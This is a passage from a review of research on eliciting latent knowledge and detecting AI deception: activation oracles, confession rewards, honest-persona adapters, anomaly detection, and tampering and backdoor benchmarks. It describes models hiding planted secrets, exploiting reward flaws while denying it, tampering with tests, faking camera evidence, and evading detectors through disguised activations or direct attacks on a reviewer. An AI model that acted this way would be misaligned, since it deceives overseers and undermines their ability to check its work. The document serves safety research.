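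Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the same three kinds of model, with 20 Taboo words. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secrets. For each kind of secret, the researchers wrote two questions by hand and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts, which they could do only because they knew the answers.

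Planted secrets can also make a method seem more effective than it is. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models almost entirely on material about the secret, which left unnaturally strong traces of it in the activations. Methods that used the models' internals were then unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

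### Oracles that guess

Activation Oracles often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. Arya Jakkli and colleagues complained in March 2026 that the oracles invented details, gave answers too vague to be wrong, and were hard to evaluate because text inversion (reconstructing the input text from the activations) could explain their successes. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the LatentQA training data. When the activations don't contain the answer to a training question, the oracle can only learn to guess.

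They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new questions by splitting a target model's written reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Each question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. This rewards an oracle for reading what the target is about to do. Together with three smaller changes, the new questions raised the score on the researchers' own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero means chance. The researchers still call the gains in capability marginal and say that the oracles hallucinate frequently.

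Some of the apparent failures came from how researchers read the answers. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only half the time because it answered "No" by default. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases, and its AUROC was 0.83. The amount of input also matters. When researchers asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from a single activation and 2.10 from the last 50. The target model scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text, which is modest evidence that the activations held something the text did not.

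An owner can also ask the oracle ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the owner got an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Agreement filters out random guesses but not errors the oracle repeats, so an oracle that always worked from the recovered video would wrongly say all ten times that the diamond was there.

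*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to measure how far to trust an oracle's answer, using four oracles and the secret-word task. If the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works best. The owner can list the answers when the question is whether the diamond is still there, but not when the question is how the thief got in, if the thief used a method no person has thought of.

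Other papers describe further ways oracles can fail. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can describe. An oracle's failure to mention tampering is therefore weak evidence that the predictor forecasts none. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes that a description may draw on the describing model's own knowledge instead of the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) attempts a remedy by first turning the activation into text without reference to any question, then evaluating that text. The wording of a question can't prompt a guess in the first stage, but the text may still be only a reconstruction of the input.

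Natural language autoencoders learn by describing activations so that another model can reconstruct them, so they can be trained without an answer to every question. But a good reconstruction may mean little. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an early relative of the method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

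### Confessions with a reward of their own

A model can also report on itself, if its training doesn't punish the report. Suppose a coding model can earn 10 points only by tampering with the test that checks its code. If its developers take the points back when it admits this, admitting earns 0 and lying earns 10. If they let it keep the 10 points and add 1 for an honest report, admitting earns 11 and lying still earns 10.

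| What the model does | One combined reward | Separate reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Tampers and admits it | 0 | 11 |
| Tampers and denies it | 10 | 10 |

OpenAI researchers Manas Joglekar and colleagues used this separation in 2025, in a method they call confessions. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the method. The model writes a confession after its main answer, and the reward for honesty doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. The method makes tampering easier to find but does nothing to discourage it.

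A judge still has to decide which confessions are honest. A judge who can inspect the test files will reward a true confession about tampering with them. In the vault example, a judge who has seen only the video would reward "I kept the diamond safe" and might not reward "I put a photograph in front of the lens". Separating the rewards removes a reason to lie, but the judge still doesn't know what happened. For facts the judge can't check, honest confessions therefore depend on the model generalizing honesty from cases that someone could check.

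There is some evidence that honesty learned on one task can spread to others. Dietz and colleagues describe earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests.

### A reviewer that switches on after the answer

Training a model to confess changes the same weights that produce its main answer, so it could alter the model's other behaviour. Dietz and colleagues avoid this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The model answers with the adapter off. The developers then switch the adapter on and add an instruction to review the answer. The adapted model, which Dietz and colleagues call the honest persona, writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail". The developers delete the review before the conversation continues, so the main model never receives it as input.

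To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task with two alternative instructions. One is neutral and the other invites a fault, for example by telling the model not to upset the author of an essay it is judging. The target model answers, and Claude writes the review knowing which instruction the target had and how it responds to each. Filtering left 28,321 examples from several models, covering 11 topics such as flattery, invented statistics and attempts to gain influence.

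Claude gets this extra information because of a problem that also makes ELK hard. Dietz and colleagues observe that if someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the easiest thing for the persona to learn would be to simulate that reviewer. Training on their data penalises the simplest simulator of this kind. But the persona could instead learn to predict what Claude writes with its extra information, which is the usual weakness of using a better-informed evaluator.

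The main test used a copy of a Llama model that Anthropic researchers had designed for practice audits. The model had learned in training to exploit invented flaws in its reward, such as a preference for giving countries' populations in parentheses, and never to admit doing so. The persona had to distinguish answers that exploited such a flaw from answers that didn't.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
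|---|---|---|---|
| The altered model, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the same answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona, adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona, adapter on only for the review | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The 96% accuracy in the paper's abstract is an average over faulty and clean answers. The abstract compares it with a baseline near 0%, but that baseline measures something different, and the unadapted model scores 50% on the same average. Ordinary Llama is a more informative comparison because it shows how much a reader can tell from the answers alone. The persona does much better than ordinary Llama. It often named the invented flaw, which no outsider could have known about, so it was drawing on something the altered model had learned.

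It is less clear whether the persona reported why the model wrote a particular answer. The persona might have recognised a familiar pattern in the text, as an outsider with a list of the invented flaws could. Ordinary Llama had no such list, so comparing it with the persona doesn't show which explanation is right. The best version also keeps the adapter on while the model rereads the conversation, which slightly changes the activations. The version that reads exactly the activations behind the original answer did worse.

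Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the persona's performance comes from surface cues. They trained a persona for a Gemma model on Gemma's own answers, then swapped the instructions so that they no longer matched the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they repeated this with answers written by a Qwen model, about which Gemma couldn't have inside knowledge, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. By this estimate, surface cues account for about half the effect of the swap. The estimate doesn't apply to the 96%, which comes from a different model and test.

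The persona transferred well to most topics outside its training. A version trained without examples about exploiting rewards also averaged 96.0% on the altered Llama model. In a separate test on a Qwen model, the persona was 93.9% accurate on topics from its training and 90.6% on new ones, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for linear probes. When the researchers gave the altered Llama persona an empty conversation and asked about its behaviour in other languages, it replied that it tended to ask German speakers for tips.

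The exception was invented statistics, which the persona was very bad at detecting unless it had trained on that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, there is no hidden knowledge of the falsehood for even a direct translator to report.

A planner that searches for ways past the reviewer would be a harder test. An automated search that attacked only the main model never fooled the persona in 30 attempts, but a search that attacked the persona directly succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a short passage to the review instruction stopped the direct attack for 50 attempts on a Qwen model but made no difference on a Gemma model.

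### Confidence near the training data and far from it

Self-reports about confidence offer a cleaner test of generalisation because researchers can compute the correct report. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

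Accuracy here means the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compare it with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong. With M options and probabilities p₁ to p_M, it is

1 + (Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M.

This is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain to choose a particular one. The next table gives three invented cases with four options.

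| Probability of the correct option | Other probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that reports its consistency will be just as confident in the second case, where it is almost certainly wrong, as in the first.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, though the researchers then read the confidence from a trained probe rather than the models' words. In arithmetic, where the test questions resembled the training questions, the reports followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For one Qwen model, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test topics were further from the training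 topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The reports of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when the questions were about science or medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the reports followed accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less like the training data.

Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can learn from its training record which topics it is good at, as an outside observer could, but this works only for similar questions. It can also detect how concentrated its own answers are, which works for any question. The models learned this second method earlier in training, and could use it with activations from halfway through the network.

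This pattern is partly good news for ELK because, outside their training topics, these models mostly reported something about themselves instead of imitating the people who wrote the answer key. But output consistency describes the answer a model is about to give, which may differ from what it represents as true. A human simulator that is certain to say "the diamond is there" has a consistency of nearly one, even if it represents the diamond as missing.

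The study covers small models that answered without reasoning. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found much better reports without any training. On 100 trivia questions, the confidence that two models stated along with their answers predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement among three further answers predicted it less well, at 0.765 and 0.790, because the models repeated some mistakes every time. The two models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are uncertain. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covered 30 models, found that stated confidence was on average only weakly related to the models' internal probabilities, though more closely on easier questions and in stronger base models.

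### Injected thoughts

All these tests compare a model's report with facts outside the model or with its own answers. Researchers can also change a model's internal state and check whether the model can detect the change. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected "thoughts" into language models by adding patterns to their activations, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). The models could at least sometimes detect and describe what he had added.

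This evidence is useful because the researcher knows what changed inside the model, and the text need not reveal it. A correct description then suggests that the report depends on the activations. Karvonen and colleagues mention related work in which models explained their own computations better than other models could, which also suggests that a model has some access to its own computations that other models lack.

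The results are weaker in small open models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight of them, mixing real interventions with sham trials that had no intervention. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in all 94 scorable real trials and all 96 sham trials. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 6 of 90 real trials and 4 of 88 sham trials. These two models' answers therefore revealed almost nothing about the interventions.

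The confidence attached to those answers predicted whether they were correct slightly better than chance in Qwen (AUROC 0.647) and GLM (0.587), and no better than chance in the other six models. In those two models, as with the oracle that kept answering "No", the probabilities contained a little information that the plain answer left out. An owner who asked only whether the camera had been tampered with, and read only the yes-or-no answer, would miss that information.

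An injected thought is also a planted fact, because researchers chose a concept that people understand and added it as a pattern they could construct. The dishonest reporter that reads notes left in a predictor's state might pass such a test too.

### Planted secrets and knowledge no human has

These experiments are evidence against the simplest human simulator, a reporter that only recovers the text and answers as its reader would. Such a reporter couldn't name Maria Silva's favourite food or an invented flaw in a reward. The oracles and the honest persona sometimes named such things, for models or topics that their training had not covered. Language models can therefore learn to state some facts that a model has stored but the observations don't show.

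But these tests avoid ontology mismatch, because people already have words for the hidden facts, such as "gold", "pizza" and "the user is a woman". The researchers also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and could choose the questions and settings that worked. The owner of the vault, by contrast, knows that the diamond may be missing but can't list every way of faking the video, and has no examples of undetectable tampering for comparing methods. Cywiński and colleagues add that secrets which arise during more complex training may spread more widely through a model's activations and be harder to extract.

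Their models also give false answers for a different reason than a human simulator does. They were trained to deny a fact they could otherwise have stated, and the winning method got around the denial. A human simulator isn't suppressing a true answer it has learned to give, so getting it to speak more freely may only produce a longer account of what the viewer believes.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and that the descriptions revealed an awareness of being tested that the model had not stated. This awareness is closer to latent knowledge than a planted secret is, because no one trained the model to have it. However, the auditors could still readily understand it, and they knew that the model was being tested.

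Researchers could get closer still with facts that nobody knows during training but that somebody can check later. Neptune's existence was such a fact until Johann Galle observed the planet. Today, researchers could train a predictor on measurements, train an oracle only on questions that scientists can already answer, and record its answer to an unsettled question before anyone runs the experiment. An oracle that simulated current scientific opinion would give the answer scientists expected. If the oracle repeatedly gave a different answer that the predictor's measurements supported, and experiments confirmed it, that would be much stronger evidence of translation than recovering a secret word. The test could cover only facts that an experiment can eventually reveal, so it would leave out a vault where the tampering never shows.

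## Detecting predictions that come true for an unusual reason

The methods so far try to express a predictor's knowledge in words, or at least as a number that answers a particular question. After its contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a narrower aim. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022, proposes to explain why the predictor forecasts a visible diamond in cases where people know the diamond is safe. A detector would then flag any new plan for which the predictor makes the same forecast for a different reason. The 2021 report had named a version of this idea as its top candidate for a solution, and a year later ARC was working on almost nothing else.

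In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC researcher Neyman (2023) gives a real example of the failure such a detector should catch. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball.

### The usual reason for a visible diamond

The vault's owner starts with a trusted set of cases without tampering. Some may include an ordinary theft that the cameras record, but whenever the cameras show a diamond in these cases, it is really there. The forecast of a visible diamond is a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. ARC wants an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern from the inputs in the trusted set.

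If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove this from the weights, and is looking for an explanation weaker than a proof. The owner then checks whether the explanation still holds for each new plan whose forecast shows a diamond.

| What the thief does | Why the usual explanation fails |
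|---|---|
| Swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames | The arrangement of atoms changed, and the images match because the thief copied the diamond's appearance |
| Puts a photograph in front of the lens | The camera no longer receives light from the pedestal |
| Swaps in a copy that is exact down to each atom | Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't move them, but here a large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement |

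ARC suggests that if a diamond stayed on camera for the usual reason, it would be fair to say that nobody had stolen it.

This method detects unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection detects unusual inputs. A plan with thousands of strange actions can therefore pass if the forecast arises in the usual way, and a plan that looks routine can fail if it doesn't.

The planner discards flagged plans, just as it would discard plans that a direct translator warned about. The Alignment Research Center also hopes to catch a system that behaves well in training but later acts against its owners. The owners could shut it down when the detector flags its output, then retrain it on that case. Shutting it down and retraining it would not be enough if the shutdown could cause a catastrophe or if nobody could judge the flagged case.

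The owner gives up a lot of information, because a flag does not show whether the diamond is gone, who took it or how. A photograph, a replica or a new kind of lock might have caused the flag. But the detector does not need a way to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and many other proposals fail because they lack one. It also avoids the problem that the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on trusted cases, because it compares how forecasts arise and does not depend on what people say about them.

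### How rare a reason has to be

A real network will probably predict a visible diamond for many reasons. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in any trusted case, the predictor may have assigned tampering a small probability in some of those cases, so the best explanation of its forecasts will include tampering too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the explanation has four separate parts.

| Reason for the forecast | Share of the forecast on the trusted set |
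|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 90% |
| The door keeps the thief out | 9.9% |
| A guard comes back early | 0.07% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.03% |

The owner can't read these labels but is confident that bad reasons make up less than 0.2% of the total. Any collection of reasons that accounts for at least 99.8% of the forecast might therefore be the full set of good reasons. Under ARC's proposed rule, a plan passes only if every such collection explains its forecast.

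A plan that relies on the door passes the test, because the other three reasons account for only 90.1% and so don't qualify as a collection. The photograph plan fails, because the first three reasons qualify without the photograph. A plan that relies on the guard also fails, although it is harmless.

ARC considers such false alarms manageable. In its extreme example, a billion equally common reasons keep the diamond in view and the owner's limit is one in a billion, so each reason looks as suspicious as tampering. The owner could lower the limit by preparing the trusted set more carefully, or ask the AI system for a range of plans that rely on the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions. The rule must also restrict how finely an explanation can be divided, because if a collection could leave out any single case, the detector could flag every plan.

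### Estimates that presume independence

All this depends on a definition of "explanation" that a computer can use. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose to build one from heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. A further argument can always change the estimate, whereas it can't overturn a proof. The method also doesn't infer the answer from a random sample of cases, as an experiment would. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the principle earlier in almost the same form.

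Suppose the vault has two cameras, and the predictor forecasts that each will show a diamond in 90% of the trusted cases. If the cameras are independent, both should show one in

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of cases. But the predictor forecasts that both will show one in 90% of cases. A difference of nine percentage points over thousands of cases is too large to be chance, so something in the network must link the two forecasts.

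Now somebody points out that both forecasts depend on one internal variable, which is "on" in 90% of cases. When it is on, each camera shows a diamond, and when it is off, neither does. The new estimate is

0.9 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 × 0 = 90%,

which matches the forecasts. Under the photograph plan, this variable is off, so the argument implies that neither camera will show a diamond. The predictor forecasts that both will. The argument explains the trusted cases but not this plan, so the detector flags it, and nobody has to know that the variable stands for the diamond.

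The example works because the variable represents the diamond. Closer to the output, the network may have another variable that represents what the cameras will show. That variable would also be on in 90% of the trusted cases and would explain the link equally well, but it would be on for the photograph plan too. An explanation therefore has to trace the prediction back past this variable to the one that represents the diamond.

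The paper's main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

### Measurement tampering in code and stories

ARC also encouraged experiments, because current models can be used for hard tests of anomaly detection but not of ELK itself. One suggested test uses the Game of Life, with two sensors 50 cells apart along a diagonal. A glider that crosses the first sensor reaches the second 200 steps later. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

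Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the first benchmarks. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of one outcome. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. The other examples include fake positives, in which every measurement indicates that the outcome happened when it didn't.

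One set represents the vault with short Python programs. In each program, a list called the vault contains a diamond, and a protector and a robber each run some code. Three measurements then check the highest shine and the highest hardness of any item in the vault, and whether the vault's printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector alters the code that reports the shine and the contents, and the robber then replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness. The trusted programs use only 29 templates that never lead to tampering, and the others also use 76 more. The researchers trained on 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 others, 10% of which were fake positives.

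They first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a tampering detector without using the true outcomes of the untrusted examples. The AUROC below measures how well each model predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, before any attempt to detect tampering.

| Texts | Measurements | Prediction AUROC | Detection of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
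| Python vault programs | Shine, hardness and printed contents | 0.93 | Four techniques did much better than simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | 0.91 | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Instructions for rewriting a text | Three questions about the result | 0.75 | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of a detector trained on true labels |
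| Computer functions | Test cases | 0.80 | No technique beat the simplest baseline |

The technique that did best on the stories and the rewritten texts uses disagreement between measurements. If the shine measured in the vault is right but the hardness is wrong, somebody may have tried to tamper and failed. Researchers train a probe to tell such examples from trusted ones, hoping it will also recognise tampering that fools all three measurements. This works only if successful tampering resembles failed tampering, which ARC's list of nine features does not guarantee. Measurements can also disagree when the owner's system has done nothing wrong, for example when a thief attacks two cameras and the system manages to defend only one.

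The paper's summary table puts four techniques close to the ceiling on the vault programs, but its discussion of results states that none comes close. Roger and colleagues also note that their examples are simple and that nothing in the tests was trying to evade detection, whereas the vault's planner searches for any plan that escapes detection.

### Quirky models and planted backdoors

Detecting when a quirky model answers in its "Bob" mode is also a form of anomaly detection. According to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, the team that created the models tried this in its 2023 study and got strong results. But a detector could succeed there just by checking whether the prompt named Alice or Bob.

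In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 of each kind. The trusted prompts contained the easiest questions and four of the Alice-like names, while the test prompts contained the hardest questions and names not in the trusted set. A typical detector calculates how far a prompt's activations are from the trusted average, allowing for how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. With one such detector on the Mistral model, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on all but one set of questions.

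The best detector's average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral but only 0.791 for a Llama model of similar size. The averages on Llama's non-arithmetic questions were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. The best detectors were also trained on unlabelled test prompts, which included anomalies. Detectors trained only on trusted cases did somewhat worse, and an owner who has to catch the first theft would have only trusted cases to train on.

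The best detectors scored 0.806 and 0.926 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. This favours the approach, because it shows the detectors were responding to something other than a wrong output. But no detector worked across all models and tasks, and Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be good enough only when little is at stake.

Most detectors of this kind compare activations, which an attacker can train a model to disguise. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead compare how the loss on each case responds to changes in the network's weights. They make many small changes to the weights and record how the loss changes on the new case and on trusted ones, treating the model's own answer to the new case as correct. If the new case relies on the same mechanism as the trusted ones, their losses should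 rise and fall together. The changes in loss below are invented.

| Case | Nudge 1 | Nudge 2 | Nudge 3 | Nudge 4 | Correlation with the trusted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted plan | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| New plan that guards the diamond | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 0.99 |
| Photograph plan | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The researchers tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later switches on with a trigger. On image models, across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, the method's average effectiveness rating was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was consistently at least 0.98, even when disguised activations defeated other detectors.

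These results are much better than those for quirky models, but backdoors may be easier to detect than tampering. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it tends to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour. But a predictor also needs its knowledge of photographs and lenses for ordinary scenes, so its losses on a photograph plan might well rise and fall with those on trusted plans.

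### New but harmless reasons

In preliminary tests, the same method could also pick out images unlike those the model normally handles. This helps in detecting strange inputs, but it points to a serious objection. A vault owner wants an advanced system partly because it may find better defences than people can. Suppose the diamond stayed in view in the trusted cases only because nobody tried to take it. A clever new defence would keep it in view for a different reason, so the detector may flag the defence as it might a photograph of the diamond. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* argued that the typical important case is one where people want things done for unusual reasons.

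The Alignment Research Center called this a more severe problem than the rare false alarms, and gave three replies. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still carry out plans that no person could devise or follow. In some other uses, such as catching a system that acts against its owners, people could examine whatever the detector flagged. Most importantly, a second sensor might help tell new defences from tampering.

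Suppose a camera watches the diamond, which sits on a plate that measures pressure. If the system stops a thief in a new way, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. If a thief tampers with both sensors, their readings agree because of the tampering. A detector could trace the two readings back to the nearest cause they share, which is the diamond's presence when a defence works, whether old or new, and the thief when the sensors have been tampered with.

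ARC put this idea aside until it knew more about how explanations would work. The idea would address the objection directly, but it requires the detector to separate "the diamond is there" from all of its causes and effects, which is close to the original problem of finding the diamond in the predictor's model.

A treacherous system raises the opposite difficulty. ARC hopes that the system's forecasts will depend on its beliefs in training and on its strategy later, and that a detector can tell the two apart. But if the system always gives whatever answer serves its aims, one could equally say that it acts for the same reason throughout. The detector would have to distinguish reasons finely enough to catch the change of strategy, but not so finely that it flags new defences.

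### Two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

A good definition of "different reason" wouldn't help if telling the reasons apart took too much computation. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with prime numbers. If n is prime and a is any smaller positive whole number, dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. The Fermat test checks this for a random a. Almost every number that passes is prime, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a even though they aren't prime.

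The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the Fermat test because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its prime factors, all divide 560. A prime passes for the simpler reason that its only prime factor is itself. Someone who used only the Fermat test to search for a prime with some rare extra property might find a Carmichael number instead, just as the planner ends up with a photograph.

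Better tests can show that 561 isn't prime. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, so dividing 67² by 561 also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave 1. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a fast test without this weakness, and ARC knows of no automatic way to derive such a test from the Fermat test. Training might similarly produce a predictor that forecasts good pictures without producing any efficient way to recognise tampering.

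ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody could efficiently distinguish. Even so, it put only about a 20% chance on there being a general principle that such mechanisms can always be distinguished, and on that principle ruling out tampering. If there is no such principle, the other proposals could also fail, because training can't produce a direct translator when no efficient procedure separates the cases, whatever the reward, and a probe can't detect a distinction that the network doesn't make.

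This may no longer count as hidden knowledge, because the predictor would in a sense not know whether the diamond was there, and an honest reporter would have nothing to report. ARC argues that developers should worry anyway, because the planner would still choose the photograph. It suggests making sensors robust enough that tampering is harder than guarding the diamond, or at least robust enough that tampering can't happen by accident. In the second case, the part of the system that proposes tampering might have to recognise what it was doing, even if the predictor didn't. Developers could also check whether the system understands its surroundings well enough to avoid this problem.

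### Explanations too large to find

Finding an explanation may be harder than defining one. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that there was "a good chance that it won't be possible", by its own plan or any other. ARC was still optimistic about the overall approach, partly because in the known hard cases, it seemed that no method could train an honest reporter. If finding explanations were the only obstacle left, ELK would have become a purely algorithmic problem, which ARC would count as progress.

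The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to build the explanation while the network trains. *Competing with sampling*, which ARC published in late 2025, describes a second algorithm that runs alongside training and records structure in the network as it forms. The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since only another algorithm has to read it. If explaining took as long as training, the total cost would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

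Watching the network during training may also be necessary. The scrambling that could hide a human simulator could in principle hide how any trained network works, so ARC doesn't expect to recover everything from the final weights.

A predictor may have learned from old videos that the guards change shift at nine, with nothing in its weights to explain why they do. An explanation of its behaviour has to take some such facts as given. But if "the system behaves well whenever people ask it to" were also taken as given, the explanation would leave out what the owner needs to know. In more recent work, ARC argues that people can safely learn about the outside world from samples, because nature hasn't been optimised to look good to them. Training has optimised the network that way, so every claim about the network needs a reason based on its structure. This distinction is sensible, but ARC has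 spent little time on the details.

### ARC's research in 2026

By 2026, ARC was concentrating on the narrower question of how to estimate a network's average behaviour without relying on random tests. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well as random testing in the same computing time. Using structure can be much faster. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, whereas about three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately and multiply them.

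The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, apparently written in the first half of 2026, illustrates the difference between sampling and heuristic estimation by asking how many whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If we check 100 of them and 60 do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A heuristic estimator starts from one half, treats the numbers as unrelated, and adjusts only for the ten cases beyond the 50 it expected, so its estimate stays at almost exactly 50%. The estimate would move further only if somebody supplied a reason to expect the unchecked numbers to resemble the checked ones. ARC wants the same caution about neural networks, because a deceptive model could behave well on every case tested.

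ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are harder because their weights have structure, and according to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. In the long term, ARC plans to record structure during training, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is low enough.

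This plan needs a detector that recognises catastrophes. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a smarter model might fool the detector, and mostly leaves that problem for later. The same problem arises in the vault example, where a detector that uses only the video will classify the photograph plan as safe. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector flags a catastrophe will then be close to zero.

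Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to fill this gap. In the 2026 post, it is an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". The post is one researcher's view, and he writes that nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. He can't say how it would work and doubts that any colleague could, although many remain optimistic that it is possible.

The current work could still help with ELK. The Alignment Research Center hopes that the explanation recorded alongside a model will include every fact the model learns, even scientific facts that no person knows. The estimator could then use the transistor effect when judging a plan. Someone would still have to specify what counts as losing the diamond, in terms the estimator could connect to that explanation.
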